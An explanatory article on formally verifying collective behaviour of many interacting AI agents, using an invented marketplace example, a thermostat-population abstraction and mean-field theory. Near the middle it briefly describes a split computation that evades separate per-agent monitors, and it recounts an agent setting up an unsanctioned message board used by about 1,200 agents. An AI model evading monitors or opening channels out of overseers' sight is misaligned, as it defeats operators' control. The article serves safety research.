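# Formal verification of collective behaviour in many interacting AI agents

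## What a guarantee about many agents would say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists developed it for software, and engineers have since applied it to robots and factory lines. Applying it to populations of AI agents is newer and harder. It is not yet known whether anyone can prove limits on what a large number of agents do together, either before or while they run.

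A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, often with tools and a memory. A population is a set of $N$ agents that share an environment and may influence one another. Its joint behaviour is how the states of all its agents evolve together, usually summarised by the share of agents in each state.

### A marketplace with 1,000 buyers

Suppose 1,000 agents buy goods on an online marketplace, and at each step every agent is idle, bidding or withdrawn. Too many simultaneous bids disrupt prices, so the operator requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the share of agents bidding stays at or below 20% throughout 100 steps. The example is invented, and all numbers calculated from it are illustrative.

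An agent's local state is its condition at one step. The joint state is the list of all 1,000 local states: agent 1 idle, agent 2 bidding, and so on. A proof needs a rule for how one joint state leads to the next. The simplest useful rule is a Markov chain, a model that moves to its next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. It allows an idle agent to start bidding with probability 0.05, or with a probability that rises with the share of agents already bidding. It cannot represent an agent that bids because it lost three auctions an hour ago unless "has lost three auctions" is part of the agent's local state. Language-model agents can carry long transcripts and written notes from step to step, so three labels will rarely be enough to describe them exactly.

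Operators also intervene, and a Markov decision process adds their choices to the chain. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a model that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. On the marketplace, the action might be a cap on how often each agent may bid. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals, lists such limits on action rates among possible ways to stabilise volatile networks of agents. A controller is a rule for choosing the action at each step. Once the operator commits to one, the model becomes an ordinary Markov chain, provided the state also records anything the controller must remember.

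A specification is a precise requirement on behaviour over time that a system either meets or violates, and temporal logic is a common language for writing one. With $b_t$ for the share of agents bidding at step $t$, the operator's requirement becomes

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathbf{G}_{[1,100]}\,(b_t \le 0.20)\big) \ge 0.99$$

Read aloud, the formula is "the probability is at least 0.99 that always, from step 1 to step 100, the share bidding is at most 20 per cent." The **G** stands for "always". Linear temporal logic, the basic version of temporal logic, also has operators for "eventually", "next" and "until", but it doesn't attach time intervals to them. The interval under the **G** comes from an extension called metric temporal logic, and the comparison with a number such as 0.20 comes from a further extension, signal temporal logic.

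The 0.99 probability applies to the whole run, which is much stricter than requiring 0.99 at each step. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a breach, a run of 100 steps would finish without a breach only about 37% of the time.

Mistakes can enter before any proof starts, when somebody turns an intention into a formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on the formal verification of agents' plans, found that translations from ordinary language into formal language usually get the syntax right but get the meaning right much less often. For example, somebody writing a formula about "bidding" has to decide whether it covers an agent with a standing automatic bid. If the formula is wrong, a proof about it can still be valid, and the operator may never notice the mistake.

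The three-state marketplace is an abstraction, a simpler model that stands in for the real system in a proof. A real agent's state includes its instructions, its transcript and the output of its tools. To apply a result about the abstraction to the real agents, the prover needs an error bound, a proven upper limit on how far the two can differ.

Verification checks a system whose controller is already in place. In correct-by-design synthesis, an algorithm takes the model and the specification and computes a controller, together with a proof that the controlled system meets the specification. For systems with randomness, Yin and colleagues write a typical result as $\mathbb{P}(\Sigma_C \models \varphi) \ge 1-\epsilon$, meaning that the system $\Sigma$ under controller $C$ satisfies the specification $\varphi$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. In the marketplace, $\varphi$ is the 20%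 limit, $C$ is the rule that sets the bidding cap, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

### Why testing each agent alone falls short

If the agents act independently, we can estimate how many will bid at once by testing one agent and multiplying its bidding rate by 1,000. Suppose each agent bids with probability 0.05 at every step, regardless of what the others do. Then about 50 agents bid at once, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the limit of 200 is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean.

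If every agent gains one extra rule, to bid at the next step whenever it sees at least 60 others bidding, an agent tested alone still behaves as before. In the population, at least 60 agents happen to bid at roughly one step in twelve. Nearly every agent then bids at the next step, and a run of 100 steps breaks the limit with probability above 0.999. Feeding the agent simulated rivals could expose the rule, but only a tester who already suspected that the number of rivals matters would think to try this.

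Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove the general point with very small agents. Each sender transmits one number and stops. Each receiver runs a dangerous program if it receives one particular number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, on every input, but a sender and a receiver together are unsafe exactly when their numbers match.

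No list of approved agents can therefore allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one, if a pair is allowed exactly when both members are on the list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. The list then also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. A more cautious list could leave out every receiver and allow only safe pairs, but it would ban many other safe pairs.

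Those agents are theoretical, but experiments with language models support the same conclusion. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that repeated interaction can produce a collective bias among agents that appear unbiased when tested alone. The bias emerged as the agents accumulated different memories from communicating with each other.

So the prover has to consider the whole population, and the direct way is to check every joint state. With three local states and 1,000 agents, there are $3^{1000}$ joint states, a 478-digit number and far too many for any computer to enumerate. If the agents are interchangeable, counting how many are in each local state cuts the number to about half a million.

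A better search algorithm will not always help either. Franco and Gershenson construct populations in which every agent is a small finite table that a checker can go through in constant time, yet deciding whether the population ever does something dangerous is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is among the hardest that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for such problems. Because this is a worst-case result, it makes a fast method for all populations very unlikely, but good bounds may still be possible for populations with helpful structure.

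### The guarantee written out

For the marketplace, a full guarantee would take this form: for these $N$ agents, in this environment, over $T$ steps,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathbf{G}_{[1,T]}\,(b_t \le 0.20)\big) \ge p, \qquad p = \hat{p} - (\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the prover computes on the abstraction, and each $\varepsilon$ is the error bound for one simplification. Suppose the three-state model gives $\hat{p} = 0.998$. Replacing whole transcripts with three labels introduces an error of at most 0.003, using estimated transition probabilities at most 0.002, and rounding at most 0.001. $p$ is therefore at least 0.992, and the operator has the guarantee. If the estimates are rougher and their error bound is 0.006, the lower bound on $p$ drops to 0.988. The requirement may still hold, but the calculation no longer proves it.

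The number in the guarantee holds only under the conditions stated before the formula. "These agents" means these versions with these instructions, so if an owner swaps the underlying model, the guarantee no longer covers the population. "This environment" means the goods, prices and messages that the agents meet. Franco and Gershenson discuss a definition of safety that requires dangerous inputs to be improbable under expected use, and they point out that it is useless against a malicious actor, who picks those inputs on purpose. The horizon matters because small risks accumulate. If a marketplace has a 1% chance of a breach in each independent run of 100 steps, the chance of at least one breach over ten runs is nearly 10%.

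A test result instead supports a statistical claim that covers only the conditions of the test. Testing has the large advantage that it uses the real agents and needs no model of them. But to conclude with 95% confidence that the breach probability is below 1%, the tester needs 299 independent runs of the whole marketplace without a breach.

In simulation, a researcher can run a model of the agents millions of times. Those runs make $\hat{p}$ very precise but leave every $\varepsilon$ unchanged. To address this gap, Schmidt Sciences asks for testbeds with a principled account of the deployment conditions under which people should and should not trust conclusions from simulation.

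Proof and testing overlap when the transition probabilities are estimated from observed runs. The error bound on those probabilities then holds only at some confidence level, and a complete guarantee has to include both the bound and that level.

### Agents with different owners

Most groups of AI agents today work for a single owner, who can in principle read every transcript and choose every agent's version. Schmidt Sciences describes an emerging arrangement in which different actors deploy agents on shared digital infrastructure. In the marketplace, for example, the operator controls little beyond the bidding rules, while 1,000 owners with competing interests control the agents.

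Some of the existing theory does not cover agents with different owners and goals. Yin and colleagues, for instance, assume that all decision-makers cooperate towards one objective against an uncertain environment, and their survey excludes games between players with different goals. Split ownership also limits what a monitor can observe. Franco and Gershenson show that one agent can run a harmless first half of a dangerous computation and send the output to another agent, which runs a harmless second half. If each agent has a separate monitor, neither monitor has anything to block. A monitor with access to both transcripts would at least cover the whole computation, but the two owners may have no arrangement for sharing them.

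On 11 June 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened a funding call, supported by Google.org, worth up to $10 million for research on many interacting AI agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, grants go up to $300,000 in one tier and $1 million in the other, and the funders expect to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

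Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) warns that new collective behaviours can emerge suddenly in large groups of agents, and that "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor these transitions". Schmidt Sciences, another funder, wants models that predict how collective capabilities and volatility change with the size, diversity and network structure of a population, and is particularly interested in possible "phase transitions".

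Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use that term for an abrupt, qualitative shift in overall behaviour after a small outside change, such as the arrival of new agents. Mathematically, the change creates or destroys an attractor, a state (or set of states) towards which the population moves and where it then stays. If the bidding habit had a trigger of 100 rivals, the marketplace would hover near 50 bidders for far longer than 100 steps. If the trigger fell to 40, that attractor would disappear, because the agents' ordinary bidding would be enough to set off the habit. The only remaining attractor would be a market in which everybody bids, and a bound proved for a trigger of 100 would no longer apply.

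Research funders have a reason to stress what is missing, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also found gaps in verifying agents' plans, which looks like an easier problem. None of the approaches it covers combines soundness (never approving a bad plan), completeness (approving every good one), scalability, faithfulness to what the plan means in the world, and little loss of usefulness.

### Three assumptions behind the bounds

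Any bound that avoids checking every one of the $3^{1000}$ states has to rely on structure, most of which comes from assumptions about how the agents respond, how much they depend on one another, and what the model includes.

One assumption is that a small change in what an agent observes changes its probabilities of acting only a little. The Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest possible ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Suppose the model is wrong by one percentage point about the share of agents bidding. If the constant is 0.5, that error shrinks to at most half a point at the next step and a quarter of a point at the one after, but if the constant is 1.5, the error can grow to more than 57 points in ten steps. Behaviour that switches on at a threshold has no Lipschitz constant because the response jumps there.

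The bounds also require that agents depend only weakly on each other, so that their individual randomness averages out in a large population. Randomness that affects many agents at once, called common noise, does not average out. If a faulty price feed has a 2% chance of setting all 1,000 agents bidding during a run, $p$ cannot exceed 0.98, and adding agents does not raise that limit.

Hammond and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash as a warning. The US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, and high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the fall, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues note that in such cases agents with similar strategies may all sell at once because they act on highly correlated signals. They add that the problem could grow much worse if a handful of frontier models make the decisions for a vast number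 of seemingly diverse agents. A thousand owners on the marketplace might then amount to only three or four independent decision-makers.

Finally, the model has to include every channel through which one agent can influence another. The marketplace model lets agents react to the share of agents bidding. If they can also message one another, its transition probabilities may be wrong, and no calculation inside the model will show by how much. Agents can even open a channel that nobody planned. Franco and Gershenson recount a hacking incident in which a single agent set up an unsanctioned message board, where about 1,200 agents eventually traded messages and files. In their sender-and-receiver example, if the model omits the single message between the two agents, a correct proof will certify an unsafe pair as safe on every input.

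## Counting agents in place of tracking each one

*Aggregation and Control of Populations of Thermostatically Controlled Loads by Formal Abstractions* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2013) gives the clearest complete example of a population model with a computed error. An electricity company can smooth demand by adjusting the thermostats of thousands of air conditioners together, but first it has to predict how much power the whole group will draw. The paper replaces the group with a much smaller model and calculates how far that model's predictions can be off. It first rounds each device's temperature to one of a finite number of values, then counts the devices at each value instead of tracking each one.

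The local state of one device has two parts, its temperature $\theta$ and its mode $m$, which is 1 when the device is on and 0 when it is off. At each step the temperature changes according to

$$\theta(t+1) = a\,\theta(t) + (1-a)\big(\theta_a - m(t)\,R\,P_{\text{rate}}\big) + w(t)$$

Here $\theta_a$ is the outside temperature, $R$ measures how well the room is insulated, and $P_{\text{rate}}$ is the rate at which a running device removes heat. The number $a$ is slightly below 1, and is closer to 1 for rooms whose temperature changes more slowly. The last term, $w(t)$, is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent across devices and steps.

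In the paper's case study, each step lasts 10 seconds, the outside temperature is 32 °C and the target is 20 °C. A device switches on above 20.25 °C, switches off below 19.75 °C, and keeps its current mode in between. Without noise, the room would take about 50 minutes to warm from the lower threshold to the upper one and about 37 minutes to cool back.

### Rounding the temperature

A temperature can take infinitely many values, and a finite Markov chain can't represent them all. The first step therefore cuts the temperature range into bins of width $\upsilon$ and picks one representative temperature in each. The model treats every device in a bin as if it were at that representative temperature. To get the probability of moving from bin $i$ to bin $j$, it takes the bell curve of the noise, centres it on the temperature $\hat\theta_i$ that the equation predicts for bin $i$ without noise,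 and measures the area that falls inside bin $j$:

$$P_{ij} = \int_{\Theta_j} t_w(\theta' - \hat\theta_i)\, d\theta'$$

Here $\Theta_j$ is the range of temperatures in bin $j$, and $t_w$ is the density of the noise. The thermostat's rule determines the next mode, so transitions into the other mode have probability zero.

For one simulation, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate divide the half degree between the two thresholds into 140 bins, each about 0.0036 °C wide. They add bins of the same width outwards until the bins cover 2.5 °C, then add one unbounded bin at each end. This gives 702 bins, and with two modes the chain has 1,404 states.

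To bound the rounding error, they ask how likely a device is to be on at step $T$, given its mode and temperature at an earlier step $k$. Calling this probability $V_k(m,\theta)$, they prove that

$$|V_k(m,\theta) - V_k(m,\theta')| \le \frac{2a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,|\theta-\theta'|$$

for any two temperatures on the same side of the switching threshold for that mode. The fraction is a Lipschitz constant. To see where it comes from, take two devices in the same mode at slightly different temperatures. Their next temperatures follow two identical bell curves whose centres are slightly apart. The curves mostly overlap, and the area where they don't overlap is at most the right-hand side of the inequality. Whatever happens afterwards, the two devices' chances of being on at step $T$ cannot differ by more than that area.

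The constant depends on the noise level $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.032$ °C, the larger of the two noise levels in the case study, the constant is about 25 per degree, so a difference of 0.001 °C changes the probability by at most 0.025. With $\sigma = 0.0032$ °C, the constant is about 252 per degree, and the same difference can change the probability by up to 0.25. The constant grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. A device with no noise would have no finite constant, because a tiny difference in its starting temperature could determine with certainty whether it has crossed a threshold by step $T$.

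Noise can't smooth out the switching, which is abrupt. A device that is off at 20.249 °C stays off for the next step, while one that is off at 20.251 °C comes on. If a single bin contained both temperatures, the model would treat the two devices alike, and the error for that bin could stay large however narrow the bins became. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate avoid this by placing bin edges exactly at 19.75 and 20.25 °C, so every bin lies entirely on one side of each threshold.

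They can do this because they know in advance the two temperatures at which the thermostat is designed to switch. A language-model agent may also change its behaviour abruptly at some price or some number of rivals, but its designers usually don't know where, and without that knowledge a prover can't put a bin edge at the jump.

### How large the rounding error gets

Let $W_1$ be the probability that the finite chain gives for the device being on at step $T$. The error for a single device then satisfies

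$$|V_1 - W_1| \le (T-1)\left[\frac{T-2}{2}\,\epsilon + \frac{2a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\upsilon\right]$$

The second term in the brackets bounds the error from rounding. A device's temperature can differ from its representative temperature by up to one bin width, so each step adds an error of at most the Lipschitz constant times $\upsilon$, and $T-1$ steps add at most $T-1$ times that amount.

The first term covers devices that leave the 2.5 °C range. The model assumes that a device far too hot will be on at step $T$ and that one far too cold will be off. Each remaining step adds at most $\epsilon$ to the chance that this assumption is wrong. A device that leaves early has more steps left in which to return, so this term grows roughly with the square of $T$. The value of $\epsilon$ is a tail probability of the bell curve, and it falls very fast as the modelled range widens.

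For example, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate report an error of 0.226 for $T=2$, the larger noise and bins 0.0036 °C wide, but their formula as printed gives about 0.090. The reported value matches the formula without the factor $\sqrt{2\pi}$, so it looks like a slip. It is harmless because a larger upper limit is still correct.

The bound is much weaker at the settings behind their main plots. One plot uses noise ten times smaller than in this example, and the other uses bins ten times wider. Either change raises the rounding error to about 0.90 per step. The error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative from the third step onwards. In the journal version of the paper, the plots run for 5 and 20 hours, or 1,800 and 7,200 steps.

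Narrower bins reduce the bound, as the theory predicts, but the number of bins becomes very large. To get the error for one device below 0.01 over just 100 steps at the larger noise level, the formula requires bins less than 0.000004 °C wide across a range of about 32 °C, or roughly nine million bins for each mode.

Some of this looseness comes from the proof. Choosing the middle of each bin as its representative would halve the rounding term. Since $V$ always lies between 0 and 1, the gains and losses between the two bell curves can't both count in full, which would give another factor of two. Even then the bound would be useless within a minute of simulated time, mainly because it adds up the worst case at every step, as if all the rounding errors pointed the same way.

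Later research has reduced this pessimism. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*, by Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate, computes a less conservative grid for linear systems with noise. *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, a dissertation from Delft, gets tighter bounds by using the way a large system splits into factors.

### Keeping only the counts

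After the first step, each device is a Markov chain with 1,404 states. A population of 500 has $1404^{500}$ joint states, a number with 1,574 digits. The second step ignores which device is which and records only how many are in each state.

If agents are identical, you can predict the next counts exactly as well from the current counts as from the state of every agent. Suppose Ann's and Bob's buying agents on the marketplace follow the same transition probabilities. The joint state in which Ann's agent is idle and Bob's is bidding leads to two agents bidding with the same probability as the joint state in which they are swapped. The same is true for every other pair of counts.

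Computer scientists call such a grouping of states a probabilistic bisimulation, meaning that any two states in the same group have equal probabilities of moving into each of the other groups. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) uses the related term "lumpable" for a chain that is still a Markov chain after its states are merged. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate prove that merging joint states with equal counts gives an exact bisimulation when all devices share one transition matrix, even if the devices start in different states.

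Language-model agents with the same model and instructions count as identical only if the local state records everything in their transcripts that affects their choices.

If the marketplace agents meet this condition, with three local states each, the number of joint states falls from $3^{1000}$ to

$$\binom{1002}{2} = 501{,}501$$

A computer can easily list that many. The air conditioners are harder, because they have so many local states. Counting 500 devices across 1,404 states still leaves a number of possibilities with about 475 digits. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate therefore never list them. They follow the shares directly with the equation

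$$X(t+1) = P^{\mathsf T} X(t) + W(t)$$

The vector $X(t)$ holds the share of devices in each state, and $W(t)$ is the random deviation from the expected shares. $P$ is the transition matrix of a single device, and $P^{\mathsf T}$ is its transpose. A model with 1,404 states has 1,404 linear equations, however many devices there are.

The deviation averages zero, and its variance in each state is

$$\operatorname{var}(W_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_r X_r\,P_{ri}\,(1-P_{ri})$$

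so it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. In the journal version, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate add that the entries of the covariance matrix stay below $1/N$ however many bins the model uses. In a large population the deviation also comes close to a normal distribution, and as $N$ grows without bound it vanishes, leaving a deterministic equation.

To see the equation at work, suppose the marketplace agents have these invented transition probabilities, with rows and columns in the order idle, bidding, withdrawn:

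$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.94 & 0.05 & 0.01\\ 0.80 & 0.15 & 0.05\\ 0.10 & 0 & 0.90\end{pmatrix}$$

If all 1,000 agents start idle, the expected share bidding is 5% after one step and 5.45% after two, then settles just below 5%. At each step, chance moves the actual share by about 0.7 percentage points. The probabilities of exceeding the operator's 20% limit at each of the 100 steps add up to less than $10^{-50}$, so a breach is extremely unlikely on these assumptions.

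### Why more devices do not shrink the bound

The two steps together give a bound on the expected power of the whole population. A running device draws $P_{ON}$, so if $y(T)$ is the true total at step $T$ and $y_{abs}(T)$ is the model's total, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[y(T)] - \mathbb{E}[y_{abs}(T)]\big| \le N\,P_{ON}\,(T-1)\left[\frac{T-2}{2}\,\epsilon + \frac{2a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\upsilon\right]$$

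This is the single-device bound multiplied by the number of devices and the power of each. Counting adds no further error. Dividing by $N$ gives a bound on the error per device that does not depend on $N$, so it is as loose for a million devices as for ten.

A large population averages out the random part of each device's behaviour, but rounding can bias every device in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared bias. In the case study, each running device draws 5.6 kW, so 500 devices draw at most 2.8 MW. An error bound of 0.090 per device allows an error of about 250 kW in the expected total, and a bound of 0.226 allows more than 600 kW.

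In the marketplace example, suppose the abstraction's estimate of each agent's probability of bidding could be off by up to 0.09 at any step. The expected share of agents bidding could then be as high as 14.5%. With 1,000 independent agents, the chance of a breach within 100 steps would still be below 0.001, so the requirement would hold. If the error could be as large as 0.226, the expected share could reach 28%, and in that worst case adding more agents would make a breach more likely.

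The theorem covers the expected total at one chosen step, while the marketplace requirement concerns the probability of a breach over a whole run. For independent agents, a prover can bound that probability as above, by bounding the chance of a breach at each step and adding up the results, but the published bound alone is not enough.

The bound also assumes that the starting temperature of every device is known. *Power-Duration Characterization of Aggregated Thermostatically Controlled Loads via Reach and Hold Sets* (2024) calls the same assumption impractical in its own model, because thermostats typically report temperature only to the nearest 0.1 to 0.5 °C. A reading that coarse covers 28 to 140 of the narrowest bins in the case study.

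### Devices that are not alike

Real rooms differ in size and insulation, so each device has its own transition matrix. The counts alone don't determine what happens next, because it also matters which devices are in which bin.

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate offer two ways around this. The simpler one replaces all the individual matrices with their average, which treats every arrangement of devices that produces the same counts as equally likely. This assumption is generally false when the devices differ, but it holds in some chains. *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* (2026) describes "exact lumpability", in which all the states merged into one are equally probable.

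A simplified marketplace without withdrawals shows how much this can matter. At each step, every idle agent starts bidding with probability 0.05. Half the agents stop bidding with probability 0.92, while the other half are slower and stop with probability 0.08. A model that uses the average stopping probability, 0.5, predicts that about 9% of agents will be bidding in the long run. The true figure is about 22%, which is over the limit, because slow agents accumulate among the bidders and make a typical bidder much less likely to stop than a typical agent.

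No formula bounds this error in advance. Measuring it requires the transition matrix of the full joint system, which is far too big to compute for any large population. More recent theory helps when the merged states almost agree. For chains in continuous time, *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) converts small tolerances on transition probabilities and rates into a bound on the lumping error. The quick and slow bidders differ far too much for this bound to help.

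The second method, clustering, sorts the devices into groups with similar parameters and treats each group as identical. It does come with a bound, provided that the transition matrix changes only gradually with the parameters:

$$\|P_\alpha - P_{\alpha'}\|_\infty \le h_a\,\|\alpha-\alpha'\|$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of a device's parameters, and $h_a$ is another Lipschitz constant. If no two devices in a group differ by more than $\upsilon_a$, the error in the expected total power grows by at most

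$$N\,\big[\bar P_{ON}\,(T-1)\,h_a + 1\big]\,\upsilon_a$$

where $\bar P_{ON}$ is the average power of a running device. The part with $h_a$ accounts for differences in how the devices behave, and the 1 accounts for differences in how much power they draw.

The paper gives an explicit formula for $h_a$ for the case where only the rooms' heat capacity varies. In the milder of its two test cases, with the range divided into five equal groups, clustering adds about 0.005 per device per step. Rounding the temperature adds about 0.63 in the same simulation, so clustering is a minor part of the problem.

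The number of groups grows quickly when several parameters vary. A device in this model has eight parameters, and dividing the range of each into five gives 390,625 groups for 500 devices. The journal version suggests instead grouping devices whose transition matrices are close, which would probably require fewer groups. In the marketplace, splitting the 1,000 agents into just two groups of 500 raises the number of count combinations to list from about half a million to nearly 16 billion, though the equation for the shares only grows from three variables to six.

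### What the simulations showed

The bound gives no useful guarantee at the plotted settings, so the evidence that the model is accurate there comes from simulation. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate simulated 500 air conditioners 50 times and compared the average total power with the predictions of their model and an earlier one by Koch, Mathieu and Callaway. The earlier model also divides temperatures into bins, but it leaves out the noise and assumes that devices are spread evenly within each bin.

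All devices start at 20 °C, so they initially switch at nearly the same times and total power swings. With the smaller noise, the earlier model follows the first two or three swings and then drifts from the simulated average. With the larger noise, it fails to produce a usable curve, while the new model follows the average closely with 144 states. Both models settle at a power level slightly different from the simulated one.

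| | Smaller noise ($\sigma = 0.0032$ °C) | Larger noise ($\sigma = 0.032$ °C) |
|---|---|---|
| States in the earlier model | 140 | 10 |
| States in the new model | 1,404 | 144 |
| Width of the new model's bins | 0.0036 °C | 0.036 °C |
| Bound on the rounding error per step | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |

The researchers chose the number of bins for the earlier model by trial and error so that it would perform as well as possible. Adding more bins didn't improve the model, and at the larger noise level the extra bins made the false swings more pronounced. The researchers acknowledge in the journal version that the comparison is still somewhat unequal, because Koch and colleagues designed their model for devices without noise.

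To study devices that differ, the researchers varied the heat capacity of the rooms. With capacities between 8 and 12 kWh/°C, the results were much like those for identical devices, and averaging was good enough. With capacities between 2 and 18 kWh/°C, clustering into 20 groups did clearly better than averaging. They also compressed an averaged model from 204 variables to 6, and after an initial mismatch, the smaller model's output stayed close to the original's. They checked this compression by simulation and didn't include it in the error bound.

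### Steering the total

The paper then uses the model to make the population follow a target level of power. The only control is the temperature setting, which a central operator changes for every device at once. The setting moves in whole bin widths, so the bin edges stay aligned with the thresholds. The operator measures only the total power, not each device's temperature.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, estimates the share of devices in each bin. At each step it uses the equation for the shares to predict how many devices are in each bin and how much power they should draw. It then compares the predicted power with the meter reading and corrects its estimate of the shares. The first controller then tries every available setting in the model and picks the one whose predicted power is closest to the target.

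In simulation, with a meter error of 0.5% of the initial power, 500 identical devices followed a target that jumped between random levels. The temperature setting moved by only a few tenths of a degree, too little for the occupants to notice. The controller performed similarly when the rooms differed. In the journal version, the averaged model and a five-group model tracked the target almost equally well, with accumulated errors that differed by less than 10%. The five-group model had no real advantage here because the averaged model is five times smaller, which makes its shares easier to estimate, and meter readings continually correct the errors of both.

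The second controller plans five steps ahead to minimise the expected squared distance from the target over that period, and it repeats the calculation at every step. Trying every sequence of settings would be slow, so the researchers limited how fast the setting can change. If it can only stay the same or move one bin up or down at each step, there are 243 sequences to check, compared with about four million if any of the 21 settings can be chosen each time. The limit delays the response. Total power took three minutes to reach its target in the 2013 version and two minutes in the journal version.

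Neither controller has a worked-out guarantee. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate state that their error bound can be extended to controlled populations but don't carry out the extension. Some targets are also impossible for any controller, because the rooms can store only so much cold. *On the range of feasible power trajectories* (2015) derives conditions that a target must satisfy before a population of thermostats can follow it. To guarantee a temporal-logic specification, the operator would need the separate methods of correct-by-design synthesis.

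### The assumption of independence

All of these results rely on the air conditioners not influencing one another directly. A room's next temperature depends on that room's current temperature, mode and noise. A change in the central setting reaches every device, but the operator chooses that setting and the model includes it as an input.

The variance of $W$ falls as $1/N$ because the noise terms are independent. The model fixes the outside temperature at 32 °C, but real rooms share their weather, so a heatwave would act as common noise.

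The marketplace is even more sensitive to this assumption. With the transition matrix above, the chance of a breach was below $10^{-50}$. If agents also follow the earlier rule of joining in when at least 60 others bid, nearly every run breaks the limit. The agents are still identical, so the 501,501 counts still describe the population exactly, but the matrix $P$ is no longer fixed because an agent's probability of bidding now depends on how many others are bidding.

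The error bound also fails. For air conditioners, the prover can bound the error for one device and multiply by $N$, because an error about one room doesn't affect the others. When agents react to the share bidding, an error about some agents changes the model's predictions for all the others, and those new errors feed back at the next step. The equation for the shares becomes $X(t+1) = P(X(t))^{\mathsf T} X(t) + W(t)$, which is no longer linear. Mean-field methods, which *Mean Field Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads as Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2025) applies to thermostats, can handle such equations by studying what happens as $N$ grows without bound.

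## The mean-field limit for agents that influence one another

Suppose the buyers on the marketplace start watching one another. An idle agent now bids with probability $0.05 + 0.5b$, where $b$ is the share of agents already bidding, so the probability is still 0.05 when nobody else is bidding. An idle agent still withdraws with probability 0.01, and bidders and withdrawn agents follow the same transition matrix as before.

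Let $i$ and $w$ be the shares of idle and withdrawn agents. The expected change in the share bidding over one step is the share that starts minus the share that stops, and the withdrawn share works the same way:

$$F_b = (0.05 + 0.5b)\,i - 0.85\,b, \qquad F_w = 0.01\,i + 0.05\,b - 0.10\,w$$

The remaining agents are idle. This expected change is called the drift. If we ignore chance, the shares follow a single curve, $x(t+1) = x(t) + F(x(t))$. If every agent starts idle, the share bidding rises to about 10% within five steps, then falls back to 8.7% as more agents withdraw. Without the copying, it would settle just below 5%.

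Real agents choose randomly, so the actual share fluctuates around this curve. The operator needs to know how far the share for 1,000 agents can deviate from the curve within 100 steps.

### Kurtz's theorem

Warnke (2019), in *On Wormald's differential equation method*, traces this approach to work by the mathematician Thomas Kurtz around 1970. Kurtz's theorem uses continuous time, in which agents change state at random moments. On the marketplace, each agent would act on its own clock, about once per step, and the curve would solve the differential equation $dx/dt = F(x)$. Bortolussi and Hillston (2012), in *Fluid Model Checking*, give the theorem in this form. Let $X^{(N)}(t)$ be the shares in a population of $N$ agents. Then for any finite horizon $T$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$,

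$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sup_{0\le t\le T} \big\|X^{(N)}(t) - x(t)\big\| > \varepsilon\Big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

The whole path stays close to the mean-field limit, the curve $x(t)$. This is much stronger than being close at one chosen moment.

The theorem requires agents in the same local state to be interchangeable, so that the share of agents in each state contains all the relevant information. It can still cover a few types of agent, because "idle, cautious" and "idle, aggressive" can be separate local states. Agents that watch only their neighbours on a network are harder to cover. *Markov processes on quasi-random graphs* (2021) handles this case by splitting the error into one part from random fluctuation and another from the network. The network part is the difference between what an agent's neighbours are doing and what the whole population is doing.

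Influence between any two agents must also be weak. In Bortolussi and Hillston's version, each event changes the state of a fixed number of agents, regardless of population size, and its rate depends on the share of agents in each state. One extra bidder among 1,000 raises every idle agent's chance of bidding by only 0.0005. A trader whom everyone copies would break this condition. A price feed that prompts everyone at once would also break it, because common randomness can keep a population correlated even in the infinite limit (Carmona and Laurière, 2026, *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*).

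The drift must have a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, which rules out agents that switch abruptly at a threshold. As $N$ grows, the starting shares must approach the starting point of the curve, and the horizon $T$ must stay fixed. The fixed horizon causes most of the trouble later.

### Why the randomness averages out

The proof is short, and it also produces an error bound for a finite population. It is easiest to follow in steps. The actual shares obey

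$$X(t+1) = X(t) + F(X(t)) + W(t)$$

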